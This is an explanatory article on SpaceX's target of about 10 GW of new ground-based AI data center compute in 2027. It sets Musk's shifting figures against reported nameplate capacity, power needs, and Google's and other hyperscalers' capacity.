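# SpaceX's plan to build 10 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2027

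## How SpaceX became a builder of AI data centers

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, says it can bring about 10 gigawatts of AI computing online in 2027. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, so it would have to build nearly six times as much in one year as in all the years before. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) nevertheless called the number real. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers and sells the data.

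### What an AI data center is, and why its size is in watts

A data center is a building full of computers that run around the clock for users elsewhere. In an AI data center, GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the computing. These chips were first made for video games, and they carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Large AI models need this both in training, when the developer adjusts the model on vast amounts of text and other data, and in inference, when the finished model answers its users.

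SpaceX installs Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia sells in racks. A rack is a tall cabinet that holds the GPUs, some ordinary processors and the wiring that connects them. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs that work together almost as one machine. Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space* gives the rack's size as 2.2 by 1.1 by 0.6 meters, roughly that of a wardrobe, and its power draw as up to 135 kilowatts, about as much as 90 electric space heaters.

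The rest of the building supports the racks. Switches and optical cables link them so that tens of thousands of GPUs can work on a single model, and storage systems supply them with data. Transformers and switchgear lower the voltage of electricity from the public grid or nearby turbines to a level the racks can use. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. At 135 kilowatts per rack, fans alone cannot remove that heat, so liquid flows past the chips and carries it to equipment outside.

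Builders measure AI data centers in watts because electricity sets the scale of nearly everything else on the site, including the turbines or grid connection, the transformers, the cooling plant, and the number of racks that can run. Floor area is a poor measure, since one hall may hold many times the computing of another, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation. But the amount of computation per watt also changes, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore uses a different unit in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It compares each chip's rated number of operations per second with that of an older Nvidia GPU, the H100, and adds up the "H100 equivalents." Gigawatts remain the usual unit in the industry, and SpaceX states its targets in them.

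A watt measures the rate of electricity use, and a watt-hour is the amount used at a rate of one watt for an hour. A rack that draws 135 kilowatts uses 135 kilowatt-hours in an hour and 3,240 in a day. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for about 7,400 such racks, or about 530,000 GPUs, counting only the power the racks draw. The average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so a data center that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as more than 800,000 homes.

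In a passage of its stock market prospectus that SemiAnalysis quoted, SpaceX compared the power needed for 100 gigawatts of computing with US electricity production. Power plants for that much computing, running without a break, could generate about a fifth of what the United States produces in a year, which was 4,400 terawatt-hours in 2025. (One hundred gigawatts times the 8,760 hours in a year is 876 terawatt-hours.) Ten gigawatts of computing running all year would use about 2 percent.

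### From xAI to SpaceX

SpaceX's AI data center business began at xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to develop AI models and whose main product is the chatbot Grok. At the end of 2023, xAI had almost no computing capacity. In 2024 it took over an existing factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and filled it with GPUs to create Colossus, now usually called Colossus 1. The project took 122 days from start to first operation, according to Fortune (2026) and SpaceX, and that speed did much to establish Musk's reputation as a builder of data centers. Colossus 1 grew to about 300 megawatts.

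A second, larger complex, Colossus 2, followed nearby. xAI bought the land in March 2025, and the site came online in January 2026, according to *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026), a news report on the prospectus. According to accounts SpaceX later published, capital spending on AI rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, when it exceeded capital spending on rockets and satellites combined.

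SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it was acquiring xAI (PitchBook, 2026). The deal included the social network X, formerly Twitter, which xAI had acquired the year before.

The stated reason for combining a rocket company with an AI company was to put AI computers in orbit. SpaceX argued in the prospectus that its reusable rockets and satellite factories would let it launch them cheaply and in large numbers. That plan is at an early stage. The US communications regulator has opened public comment on a proposal for up to a million satellites carrying these computers, but has not authorized SpaceX to operate them. The 10 gigawatts that Musk spoke of on October 20, 2026 are separate from that plan and would be built on land, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reported.

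SpaceX filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on May 20. Stratechery noted that the company sought a valuation of $2 trillion on 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion and a loss of $4.9 billion, and that adding xAI had turned a small profit into that loss. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq in June, and the offering raised net proceeds of about $85.7 billion, according to the company's second-quarter webcast (SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX then sold $25 billion of bonds, partly to repay an earlier loan, and ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities.

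Musk kept control throughout. The prospectus describes a second class of shares with ten votes each, which lets him decide any question put to shareholders. He can therefore commit the company to a very large bet, such as this plan, without first persuading the other owners.

### The turn to renting out computers

Until the spring of 2026, the Colossus sites mainly served xAI's own models and lost money. In the first quarter, SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million. Most of that revenue came from X and Grok rather than data centers.

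SpaceX then began to let other companies use the machines. One of the first was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes directly with Grok. It signed in May 2026, according to the prospectus. Anthropic's agreement covers capacity at both Colossus sites, and Robonomics' *SpaceX*, quoting the revised prospectus, puts that capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus the processors, storage and networking around them. SpaceX also named Google as a customer on its second-quarter webcast in August.

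SpaceX presented the arrangement as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" that it could take back if its own projects needed it. That can be read as prudence or as a sign that Grok had too few users to use all the capacity. Stratechery, which ranked xAI's model fifth in the field, leaned toward the less flattering view of the AI business. Both readings fit the facts, but the difference now matters less for the 10-gigawatt plan because the rentals soon began to look like more than a sideline.

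In the second quarter, new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI business's $2.6 billion in revenue. In the third quarter the business, now called Super Intelligence, took in about $7.6 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that it had passed Starlink, the satellite internet service that had supported the company until then. Computing leases and the acquisition of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, contributed to the growth. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) put total revenue at $14.6 billion, which makes AI slightly more than half of it. The income from leasing computing capacity gives SpaceX a reason to build far more than its own chatbot could use.

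### The other large builders

SpaceX is a newcomer in a field long led by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which the industry calls hyperscalers. The first three rent out computing through their cloud businesses and also run their own services, while Meta has built mainly for its own services. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a building program called Stargate, announced in January 2025 with Oracle and SoftBank as partners. But Epoch AI found that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which is why a new supplier with GPUs ready to run could find customers so fast. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the biggest individual sites, already places SpaceX at the front alongside the four hyperscalers. Outsiders know little about the hyperscalers' total capacity. Where's Your Ed At, a blog very critical of the AI industry, complains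 that the four have spent over $800 billion on capital projects in three years without disclosing how much capacity they have.

### What SpaceX has reported so far

SpaceX publishes a measure it calls nameplate compute, which is the number of GPUs installed at the end of a quarter multiplied by the power drawn by each GPU and its supporting equipment in the racks. The prospectus and the later quarterly reports give a nearly unbroken series of these figures.

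| Date | Nameplate compute (GW) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 0.3 | SpaceX, prospectus |
| March 31, 2025 | 0.3 | SpaceX, prospectus |
| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 | SpaceX, second-quarter webcast |
| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| December 31, 2025 | 0.8 | SpaceX, prospectus |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 | SpaceX, prospectus |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 | SpaceX, second-quarter webcast |
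| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 | Cape Fear Advisors |

The last figure comes from the third-quarter results, as reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) and in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter that checks the company's promises against its filings. On the October 20 call, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen gave a later estimate, for the end of October. Cape Fear Advisors found that two transcripts record his estimate as 2.2 gigawatts and a third as nearly 2.

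Capacity almost tripled in the year to September 2026, but that growth amounted to only 1.1 gigawatts. The best quarter in the table added about 0.4 gigawatts, while building 10 gigawatts in a year would require an average of 2.5 gigawatts per quarter.

The series deserves more trust than Musk's remarks about single sites. He said that Colossus 2 offered 1 gigawatt when it opened in January 2026, but satellite images from that month reportedly showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. SpaceX's own table shows 1 gigawatt across both sites at the end of March, with about 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, which leaves about 700 megawatts for Colossus 2. Still, the nameplate compute figures are not part of the audited accounts, and they include installed GPUs that the site cannot yet power or cool.

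In its third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), SpaceX cautions investors that its statements about the future may prove wrong. The factors it lists include its ability to expand nameplate compute, finish its data centers, and obtain enough power, GPUs and other critical components.

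## What the 10 and 13 gigawatt figures measure

Musk has used the 10-gigawatt figure in two ways. In August 2026, he said SpaceX would have a total of roughly 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027. In October, he said it would add 10 gigawatts during 2027 to the roughly 3 gigawatts he expected it to have at the start of the year, for a total of 13. SpaceX also has a separate, larger target for power and cooling.

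### August: a total close to 10 gigawatts

*Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis told its paying customers on June 23, before any public statement, that suppliers were discussing an order for 5 to 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2027.

Six weeks later, on August 4, SpaceX held its first earnings call as a public company. Musk said he expected the company to end 2026 with over 2 gigawatts of compute. He said its "cumulative compute online" would be several times higher a year later, "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts of compute," according to SpaceX's transcript. This figure is a total, so it includes compute already online at the end of 2026. Taken literally, it could be anything above 7.5 gigawatts.

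Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Musk to confirm the figure as nameplate compute and to say how clearly he could see the permits, chips and turbines for it. Musk answered mostly in terms of power and cooling instead. He said SpaceX had a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts online by the end of 2027, but that he did not expect to reach it. He wanted projects that would total 20 gigawatts if all went well, so that if about a quarter of them ran late, SpaceX would still have "something close to 15 GW" at the power plants. On chips, he said SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia that it would get a very significant share of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. He did not mention permits in his reply.

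Press accounts varied in how carefully they reported these figures. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) correctly labeled the 20 and 15 gigawatts as power and cooling, but presented them as a bolder answer to the question of how much compute SpaceX could bring online. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* distinguished the power target from installed compute and described the 20 gigawatts as an aspiration, not Musk's base forecast. Bavto (2026), writing for the data center site Baxtel, listed all the figures in one table and warned that the power-and-cooling row was not comparable with the rest.

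On August 7, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Musk "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, and perhaps well over 10. Musk had given only a total on the call, so the range appears to come from subtracting the 2 gigawatts expected at the end of 2026 from a total of 8 to 10. The "well over 10" cannot come from the same subtraction and may reflect the power target or what SemiAnalysis had heard from suppliers. Their own forecast was that SpaceX would "build about 10GW by year-end 2027." This could be a total, but elsewhere in the article they ask whether SpaceX can build more than 10 gigawatts in a single year, which suggests additions. The two readings differ by 2 gigawatts, which is more than SpaceX had installed at that point.

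In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*, published on August 13, Musk was quoted repeating the total to employees, saying he was "aiming to get to 10 GW" by the end of the following year. He told them this was about 10 times more than SpaceX had done so far. Ten gigawatts is about seven times the 1.4 gigawatts installed in June, which matches the multiple in the article's title.

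### October: 10 gigawatts more

Musk raised the target on the third-quarter call on October 20. Cape Fear Advisors quoted him as "highly confident of 10 gigawatts incremental" in 2027. He expected about 3 gigawatts, or perhaps 2.5 to 3, at the end of 2026, and said he would be "surprised if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts" by the end of 2027.

The context shows that the 13 gigawatts are a total, although "brought on" by itself could describe an addition. In the Chinese translation of the call in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a report on a financial news site, Musk first says that the 10 gigawatts come on top of the 3 expected at year-end, and then restates this as 13. The primary record of the call is a replay on X, and published transcripts of it disagree in places. But the two discrepancies that Cape Fear Advisors found concern the estimate for the end of October and the number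 of GPUs per month, and do not affect the 10 or the 13.

At the low end of Musk's figures, SpaceX would finish 2026 with 2.5 gigawatts and add 10 in 2027, for a total of 12.5. That is half a gigawatt short of the 13 he would be surprised to miss. The gap is small compared with the target, but it is more than SpaceX added in its best quarter so far.

The power target, like the compute target, changed from a total to an amount added during the year. In August, the target was a total of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027. In October, Musk spoke of adding 20 gigawatts during 2027, which he called difficult but not impossible. He also mentioned a small but "non-zero" possibility that SpaceX would have more than 20 gigawatts of compute running that year. A headline about SpaceX and 20 gigawatts could refer to any of these.

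### Thirteen in total, or thirteen more

On November 3, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SpaceX had raised its estimate to "~13GW in 2027." They compared this amount with what Google had built over decades and gave SpaceX 1.5 years to match it. Taken literally, this means 13 gigawatts of new capacity, in either one year or a year and a half. But the figure matches the total that Musk had given two weeks earlier. If 13 gigawatts is the total, then in the 18 months from the end of June 2026 to the end of 2027, SpaceX would add 11.6 gigawatts to the 1.4 it already had.

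Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, published two days later, correctly adds the 10 gigawatts to 3 for a total of 13. But it describes the 3 gigawatts as existing, when they were a forecast for the end of the year. SpaceX had reported 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September.

The table shows what each reading would mean, starting from the 1.4 gigawatts of June 2026. For the end of that year, it uses either 2 gigawatts, rounded down from the "over 2" that SpaceX forecast in August, or the 3 that Musk forecast in October.

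| Reading | Total at end of 2027 (GW) | Added during 2027 (GW) | Added since June 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in total, with 2 at the end of 2026 | 10 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 10 added in 2027 to 2 | 12 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 10 added in 2027 to 3 | 13 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 13 added in the 18 months from June 2026 | 14.4 | 11.4 to 12.4 | 13 |
| 13 added in 2027 to 3 | 16 | 13 | 14.6 |

The lowest and highest totals are 6 gigawatts apart, more than three times what SpaceX had installed by the end of September. Musk raised his target by less than that between August and October. If "closer to 10" meant 10, the total rose by 3 gigawatts, but the amount to install in 2027 rose by only 2, because in October he expected SpaceX to install one gigawatt more before 2027 than he had expected in August.

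Whether SpaceX meets its goal can also depend on whether it is judged by the capacity it adds in 2027 or by its total at the end of that year. If it ends 2026 with 2 gigawatts and adds exactly 10 in 2027, it will have kept the promise to add 10 but missed the total of 13. If a large batch of GPUs meant for December 2026 arrives in January, the delay would raise the amount added in 2027 without changing the final total. The total at the end of 2027 is the better test because late deliveries in 2026 cannot improve it.

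### Power for the chips and power for the building

SpaceX's compute figures all appear to be nameplate compute. Johnsen used that measure for the 1.4 gigawatts on the August call. Jonas also used it when he asked about the 10 gigawatts, and Musk did not correct him. Nameplate compute covers only the racks and leaves out cooling, electrical losses and everything else the facility uses, according to the definition that Cape Fear Advisors took from SpaceX's second-quarter filing.

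A site therefore needs more electricity than its nameplate compute. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness, the electricity that enters the facility divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. If the ratio were 1.2, for example, cooling and losses would add a fifth to the electricity the computers use. September's 1.7 gigawatts would then need about 2 gigawatts of supply, and 13 gigawatts would need 15.6.

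That last figure is slightly more than the 15 gigawatts of power Musk expected in August. So the August forecast, which seemed ample for 10 gigawatts of compute, might have been too low for 13, even without counting spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance. The higher power target in October is consistent with the higher compute target, though there may have been other reasons for it.

A gigawatt of SpaceX's compute does not necessarily equal a gigawatt in another company's announcement, which may refer to the whole facility, contracted electricity, or grid connection capacity. Cape Fear Advisors considered nameplate compute useful mainly for comparing SpaceX's own figures from quarter to quarter, as long as the definition stays the same.

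### Why Musk wants more power than GPUs

In August Musk explained why he was aiming for so much more power and cooling than compute. He called it the logical choice "given the relative expense of GPUs versus balance of system," meaning everything in a data center other than the GPUs. Because the GPUs cost far more, leaving a turbine idle for some months wastes a smaller investment than leaving a hall full of GPUs without electricity.

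Figures for another company, the cloud provider Nscale, give a rough idea of how much of a data center's cost is equipment. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Nscale had committed about $28 million per megawatt for equipment, and that one of its sites would cost about $37 million per megawatt in total. If the two figures are comparable, equipment accounts for about three quarters of the cost.

The income SpaceX would lose is a further reason. Musk guessed in August that each watt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would bring in $30 to $50, and Tom's Hardware quoted him applying that rate per year. At that rate, SpaceX would lose between $2.5 billion and $4.2 billion a month for each gigawatt of idle GPUs. His guess may well be too high, since Cape Fear Advisors put the current level at about $15 a watt. Even at that lower rate, a month's delay would cost $1.25 billion per gigawatt, and the GPUs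 would be a month closer to being out of date.

Musk gave a related reason on the October call. According to 金融界's translation, he said that power, cooling and other infrastructure limited AI deployment more than chips did, and that SpaceX planned 20 gigawatts of this infrastructure so that it would not hold back the expansion.

The intended power surplus does not exist yet. By early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues could find a little over 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control, less than half of the 20 gigawatts, against more than 9 gigawatts of data center capacity on its way. Their count may miss turbines that SpaceX has ordered without any public trace. They wrote that SpaceX builds the sites so fast that it often settles the power supply during construction, which is close to the reverse of Musk's rule.

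### From an announcement to a paying customer

A project's planned gigawatts can appear in the news long before it has any GPUs. In late November, Musk gave the name Colossus 3 to a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, for which SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The county is scheduled to vote on the plan on December 9, but the state's attorney general has asked it to wait. The 6 gigawatts are announced capacity, which SpaceX has so far only requested. If all of it became compute by the end of 2027, it would fill slightly more than half of the gap between 1.7 and 13 gigawatts.

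Identified capacity is capacity that analysts believe they have located, whether or not the company has announced it. On September 14, SemiAnalysis told customers that it had found more than 2 gigawatts of new sites at Colossus 2 and at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket complex in Texas, before any data hall there had walls. By November its count had passed 9 gigawatts. An analyst's identification is better evidence than a press statement because it is tied to a specific piece of land, but it also depends on the analyst's guess about what SpaceX will build there and how soon.

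Counting capacity under construction involves less guesswork. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several sites at the start of November. This figure overlaps with the 9 gigawatts because the analysts' identified buildings include those under construction, so adding the two would count some halls twice.

Nameplate compute counts the GPUs installed after construction, whether or not they all run. GPUs count as operating capacity only once they have enough power and cooling to run. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceX would have nearly 1.44 million GPUs by year-end and was still building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online.

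Even a running GPU may not earn money directly. On the August call, Johnsen said SpaceX had signed $6.7 billion of new cloud agreements in the first weeks of the third quarter, for service over six months, but that the income would only begin to build in October. SpaceX also keeps some machines for itself, and Musk guessed that training Grok would take about 10 percent of its compute in the future. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues made a more cautious revenue forecast, assuming that only half of the capacity added in 2027 would bring in money.

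If Musk means nameplate compute, his 13 gigawatts figure counts installed GPUs. SpaceX could therefore reach the target by its own measure while some of the GPUs still lack turbines to power them and others run Grok, earning no rental income.

### Land and orbit

Both the 10 and 13 gigawatt figures cover only computers on the ground, not those that SpaceX wants to put in orbit. Musk introduced both figures on the October call while describing how SpaceX had assigned a team from its space business to ground-based computing.

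The satellite for the orbital plan is called Starmind. Musk described it in August as essentially an optimized version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in October that launches would begin in 2027. SpaceX bases its case for computing in orbit on sunlight, telling investors in its prospectus that AI infrastructure in space could use the "virtually limitless power of the Sun."

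The first satellites could hardly affect a target of this size. If each one drew as much power as a present-day rack, about 135 kilowatts, a hundred of them would draw 13.5 megawatts, about a thousandth of 13 gigawatts. Musk also wants to install the satellites' Starmind design in data centers on the ground, because he expects it to be simpler and cheaper than Nvidia's standard rack.

### The claims in order

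In this table, "compute" means SpaceX's computing capacity, which the company reports as nameplate compute. The date given for Musk's remarks to employees is the date of the press report.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Amount | Added or total | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | SemiAnalysis, to customers | 5 to 10 GW | Added in 2027 | An order that suppliers were discussing |
| August 4 | Musk and Johnsen | Over 2 GW | Total, end of 2026 | Compute |
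| August 4 | Musk | "Closer to 10" GW than 5 | Total, end of 2027 | Compute |
| August 4 | Musk | 20 GW as a "tentative target," about 15 GW expected | Total, end of 2027 | Power and cooling |
| August 7 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, on Musk's aim | 6 to 8 GW, possibly well over 10 | Added in 2027 | Compute |
| August 7 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, own forecast | About 10 GW | Unclear | Compute |
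| August 13 | Musk, to employees | 10 GW | Total, end of 2027 | Compute |
| October 20 | Musk | About 3 GW, perhaps 2.5 | Total, end of 2026 | Compute |
| October 20 | Musk | 10 GW | Added in 2027 | Compute |
| October 20 | Musk | At least 13 GW | Total, end of 2027 | Compute |
| October 20 | Musk | 20 GW | Added in 2027 | Power and cooling |
| October 20 | Musk | Over 20 GW, a "small possibility" | Total, during 2027 | Compute |
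| November 3 | Knuhtsen and colleagues, on SpaceX's estimate | About 13 GW | Worded as an addition, but matches Musk's total | Data center capacity |
| November 5 | Tom's Hardware | 10 GW on top of 3 GW | Added in 2027, for a total of 13 | Data center capacity |

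## The comparison with everything Google has built since 1999

On November 3, 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that in a year and a half SpaceX would build about 13 gigawatts, "roughly equivalent to all of Google's datacenter capacity from 1999-2026." They added that no company had ever built so much in that time. If the 13 gigawatts are instead SpaceX's total at the end of 2027, as Musk's figures suggest, the amount to compare with Google's is 11.6 gigawatts.

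The Google side of the comparison is also ambiguous. It could mean the capacity Google has in 2026 or everything it has ever built, including equipment it has since scrapped. The Tom's Hardware headline refers to Google's "entire lifetime capacity", which suggests everything ever built. The 2026 capacity is more likely, because SemiAnalysis tracks capacity site by site and has little reason to count scrapped equipment.

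Knuhtsen and colleagues did not publicly explain how they arrived at the Google figure. It presumably comes from SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a database of more than 5,000 facilities that includes those Google built and those it leases. The database uses critical IT power, the power a data center can deliver to its computers, excluding power for cooling. Unlike SpaceX's nameplate compute, this measure includes a hall's full capacity even when the hall is half empty.

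### What Google's electricity use implies

Google does not publish its total capacity, but it does report how much electricity its data centers use. In 2025 they used 42,415,800 megawatt-hours, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, a limited check of the environmental figures of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw was:

42,415,800 MWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 4,842 MW, or about 4.8 GW

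This is a little over a third of 13 gigawatts. The comparison could still be right, because a company's data centers can draw far more power than they use on average. Servers seldom all run at their rated power at once, and demand for services such as search and video falls at night. Operators keep spare capacity for growth and breakdowns, and a new hall may take months to fill with machines. Cooling equipment must be sized for the hottest afternoon of the year, though this adds nothing to critical IT power.

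The average for 2025 is also out of date. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), Google's data centers used 38.4 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If their use grows steadily at that rate, they were drawing about 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and will be drawing about 7.8 at the end of 2026. That would be about 60 percent of a 13-gigawatt capacity, which is plausible because Google's load varies and its newest halls are still filling up.

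The electricity figure includes overhead for cooling at Google's own sites. At leased sites it appears to cover only the computers, because Alphabet accounts for the landlord's cooling separately. Google's overhead is low. On an investor call about energy, Alphabet (2025) said that Google's data centers used 84 percent less energy for cooling and power distribution than the industry average. If a typical data center needed 55 watts of overhead for every 100 watts of computing, Google's would need about 9. Removing that overhead would lower the 60 percent to about 55 percent.

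Google's clean energy contracts are also measured in gigawatts, so they are easy to mistake for data center capacity. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company contracted over 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, and S&P Global counted nearly 35 gigawatts in all. These figures are the maximum outputs of power plants, many of which are solar farms that produce nothing at night.

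### Independent estimates

Wells Fargo analysts put Google's capacity higher than SemiAnalysis did. In February 2026, Reuters' *BUZZ-Wells Fargo highlights Alphabet's compute capacity edge* reported their estimate of 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and their forecast of 35 by 2028. If the forecast is for the end of 2028, steady growth would give Google 20 to 22 gigawatts at the end of 2026. SpaceX's 13 would then be about two thirds of that.

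The Wells Fargo estimate is harder to reconcile with the electricity data. It would mean that Google was using only about 38 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. That is possible, but the bank may have used a broader measure than SemiAnalysis, such as the power of whole sites or capacity that Google had secured but not yet filled.

In a third, much lower forecast, 451 Research, cited by S&P Global, expects Google's capacity to grow by more than 55 percent by 2030. That looks too low, because Google's electricity use rose by more than 36 percent in 2025 alone. The forecast may be based on projects that are already known.

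Epoch AI measures AI computing rather than total capacity, so its data can't establish how much Google has built. Its database of individual sites covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, too little to calculate a total for Google. Epoch AI also analyzed chip sales and found that Google had more AI computing at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Most of it came from TPUs (tensor processing units), the AI chips that Google designs itself.

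Thirteen gigawatts is therefore a reasonable estimate of Google's capacity in 2026, but nobody outside Google can confirm it, and the true number could be 50% higher.

### Why equal gigawatts are not equal computing

Much of Google's capacity is used for work other than AI. The company built data centers for search, YouTube, email and cloud storage long before chatbots, and those services still need them. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, had over 1 gigawatt of capacity, about 500 megawatts of it for AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Those sites may not be typical of the whole company, but if about half of Google's capacity everywhere were for AI, 13 gigawatts would include 6.5 for AI, while nearly all of SpaceX's capacity would be for AI.

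Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips that major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. To account for that overhead, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies a site's computing power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most others. With those multipliers, SpaceX's 13 gigawatts would become roughly 16 to 18, more than half of that 30-gigawatt total.

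Newer machines would also give SpaceX an advantage in computing per gigawatt. Google's capacity in 2026 is a mixture of old and new equipment, whereas SpaceX would fill most of its data centers with chips from 2026 and 2027. Alphabet said that its own data centers delivered six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as five years earlier.

Google has also replaced its servers repeatedly since 1999, often in the same buildings. Its present capacity counts a hall only once, even if the hall has held three generations of servers. Counting the discarded servers as part of "everything Google has built" would bring the total well above 13 gigawatts, although most of them would be of little use today.

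Comparing Google's newest chips with Nvidia's is harder. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) reports a 30-fold improvement in TPU power efficiency with Ironwood, a recent TPU, but that compares only Google's own chips. Epoch AI warns that its conversions into H100 equivalents are approximate, because chips differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability as well as rated speed. The conversions work better for training than for inference, which is much of what SpaceX's customers would pay for.

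A gigawatt of data centers takes more work to build if it has to be more reliable. A data center that runs search or a bank's cloud systems has to keep going when a transformer fails, so its builder installs spare equipment and a second power route, which add nothing to its capacity in gigawatts. Alphabet prefers to connect its data centers to the public grid, partly because many power plants back one another up there. AI training can tolerate more interruption, since a developer can save the model's progress and resume later. Google has agreed with two US utilities to reduce the power it uses for machine learning when the grid is strained. If SpaceX builds with fewer spares, some of its speed comes from building something simpler. But customers that use its GPUs to answer their own users will want the GPUs to stay on.

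The largest difference is that SpaceX would have its 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, while the Google figure stops in 2026. On the Wells Fargo path, Google would have 26 to 28 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about twice as much as SpaceX. Google would have added 11 to 13 of those gigawatts in 2026 and 2027, about as much as SpaceX's planned total. Much of that would be new AI equipment, added to what was already the world's largest stock at the end of 2025. So even if SpaceX meets its target, Google will probably still have more useful computing, both for AI and for everything else. Google will also use some of SpaceX's machines, since it rents GPUs from SpaceX.

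### What the other builders plan for 2027

SpaceX is unusual in giving a target in gigawatts for a single year. Alphabet mainly gives investors forecasts in dollars. It raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion, with about 60 percent for servers, and expects to spend more in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026).

Amazon aims to double its power capacity by the end of 2027, Chen (2026) reported in July in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, but this is hard to compare with SpaceX's plan without a starting figure. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's October earnings call, put its capital spending at about $220 billion in 2026 and "significantly" more in 2027. Chief executive Andy Jassy said on the call that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is roughly 185,000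 a month. The count includes Amazon's own Trainium chips, so it does not translate directly into gigawatts.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted more than 10 gigawatts of Microsoft leases, cloud contracts, power agreements and construction starts in 2026 up to early August. They expected most of this to add capacity late in 2027 and in 2028, so it will not help much that first year. Galileo Research (2026), a compilation of company figures and press reports, put Microsoft's operating capacity at about 6 gigawatts in early 2026 and reported that the company had added 1 gigawatt in a single quarter. SpaceX would have to add an average of 2.5 gigawatts per quarter in 2027.

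Meta contracted for over 5 gigawatts from cloud and data center providers in the first half of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. That count excludes the sites Meta is building itself. Meta's two largest campuses alone had 2.5 gigawatts under construction.

OpenAI differs from the others because it rents nearly all its computing. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosures that the company used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its use roughly tripled each year, which is not far from SpaceX's planned growth from 3 to 13 gigawatts, but OpenAI started from a smaller base and had several suppliers build its capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft, one of those suppliers, covers about 7 gigawatts.

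| Company | Company statement | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 10 GW added in 2027, for a total of about 13 | About 10 GW built by the end of 2027 (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) |
| Google | More capital spending in 2027 than the $195 billion to $205 billion of 2026 | 6 to 7 GW added in 2027, if growth is even between Wells Fargo's figures for 2025 and 2028 |
| Amazon | Power capacity to double by the end of 2027; "significantly" more capital spending than the $220 billion of 2026 | Capital spending on a par with SpaceX's in 2027 (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) |
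| Microsoft | – | Over 10 GW contracted in 2026, for late 2027 and 2028 (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) |
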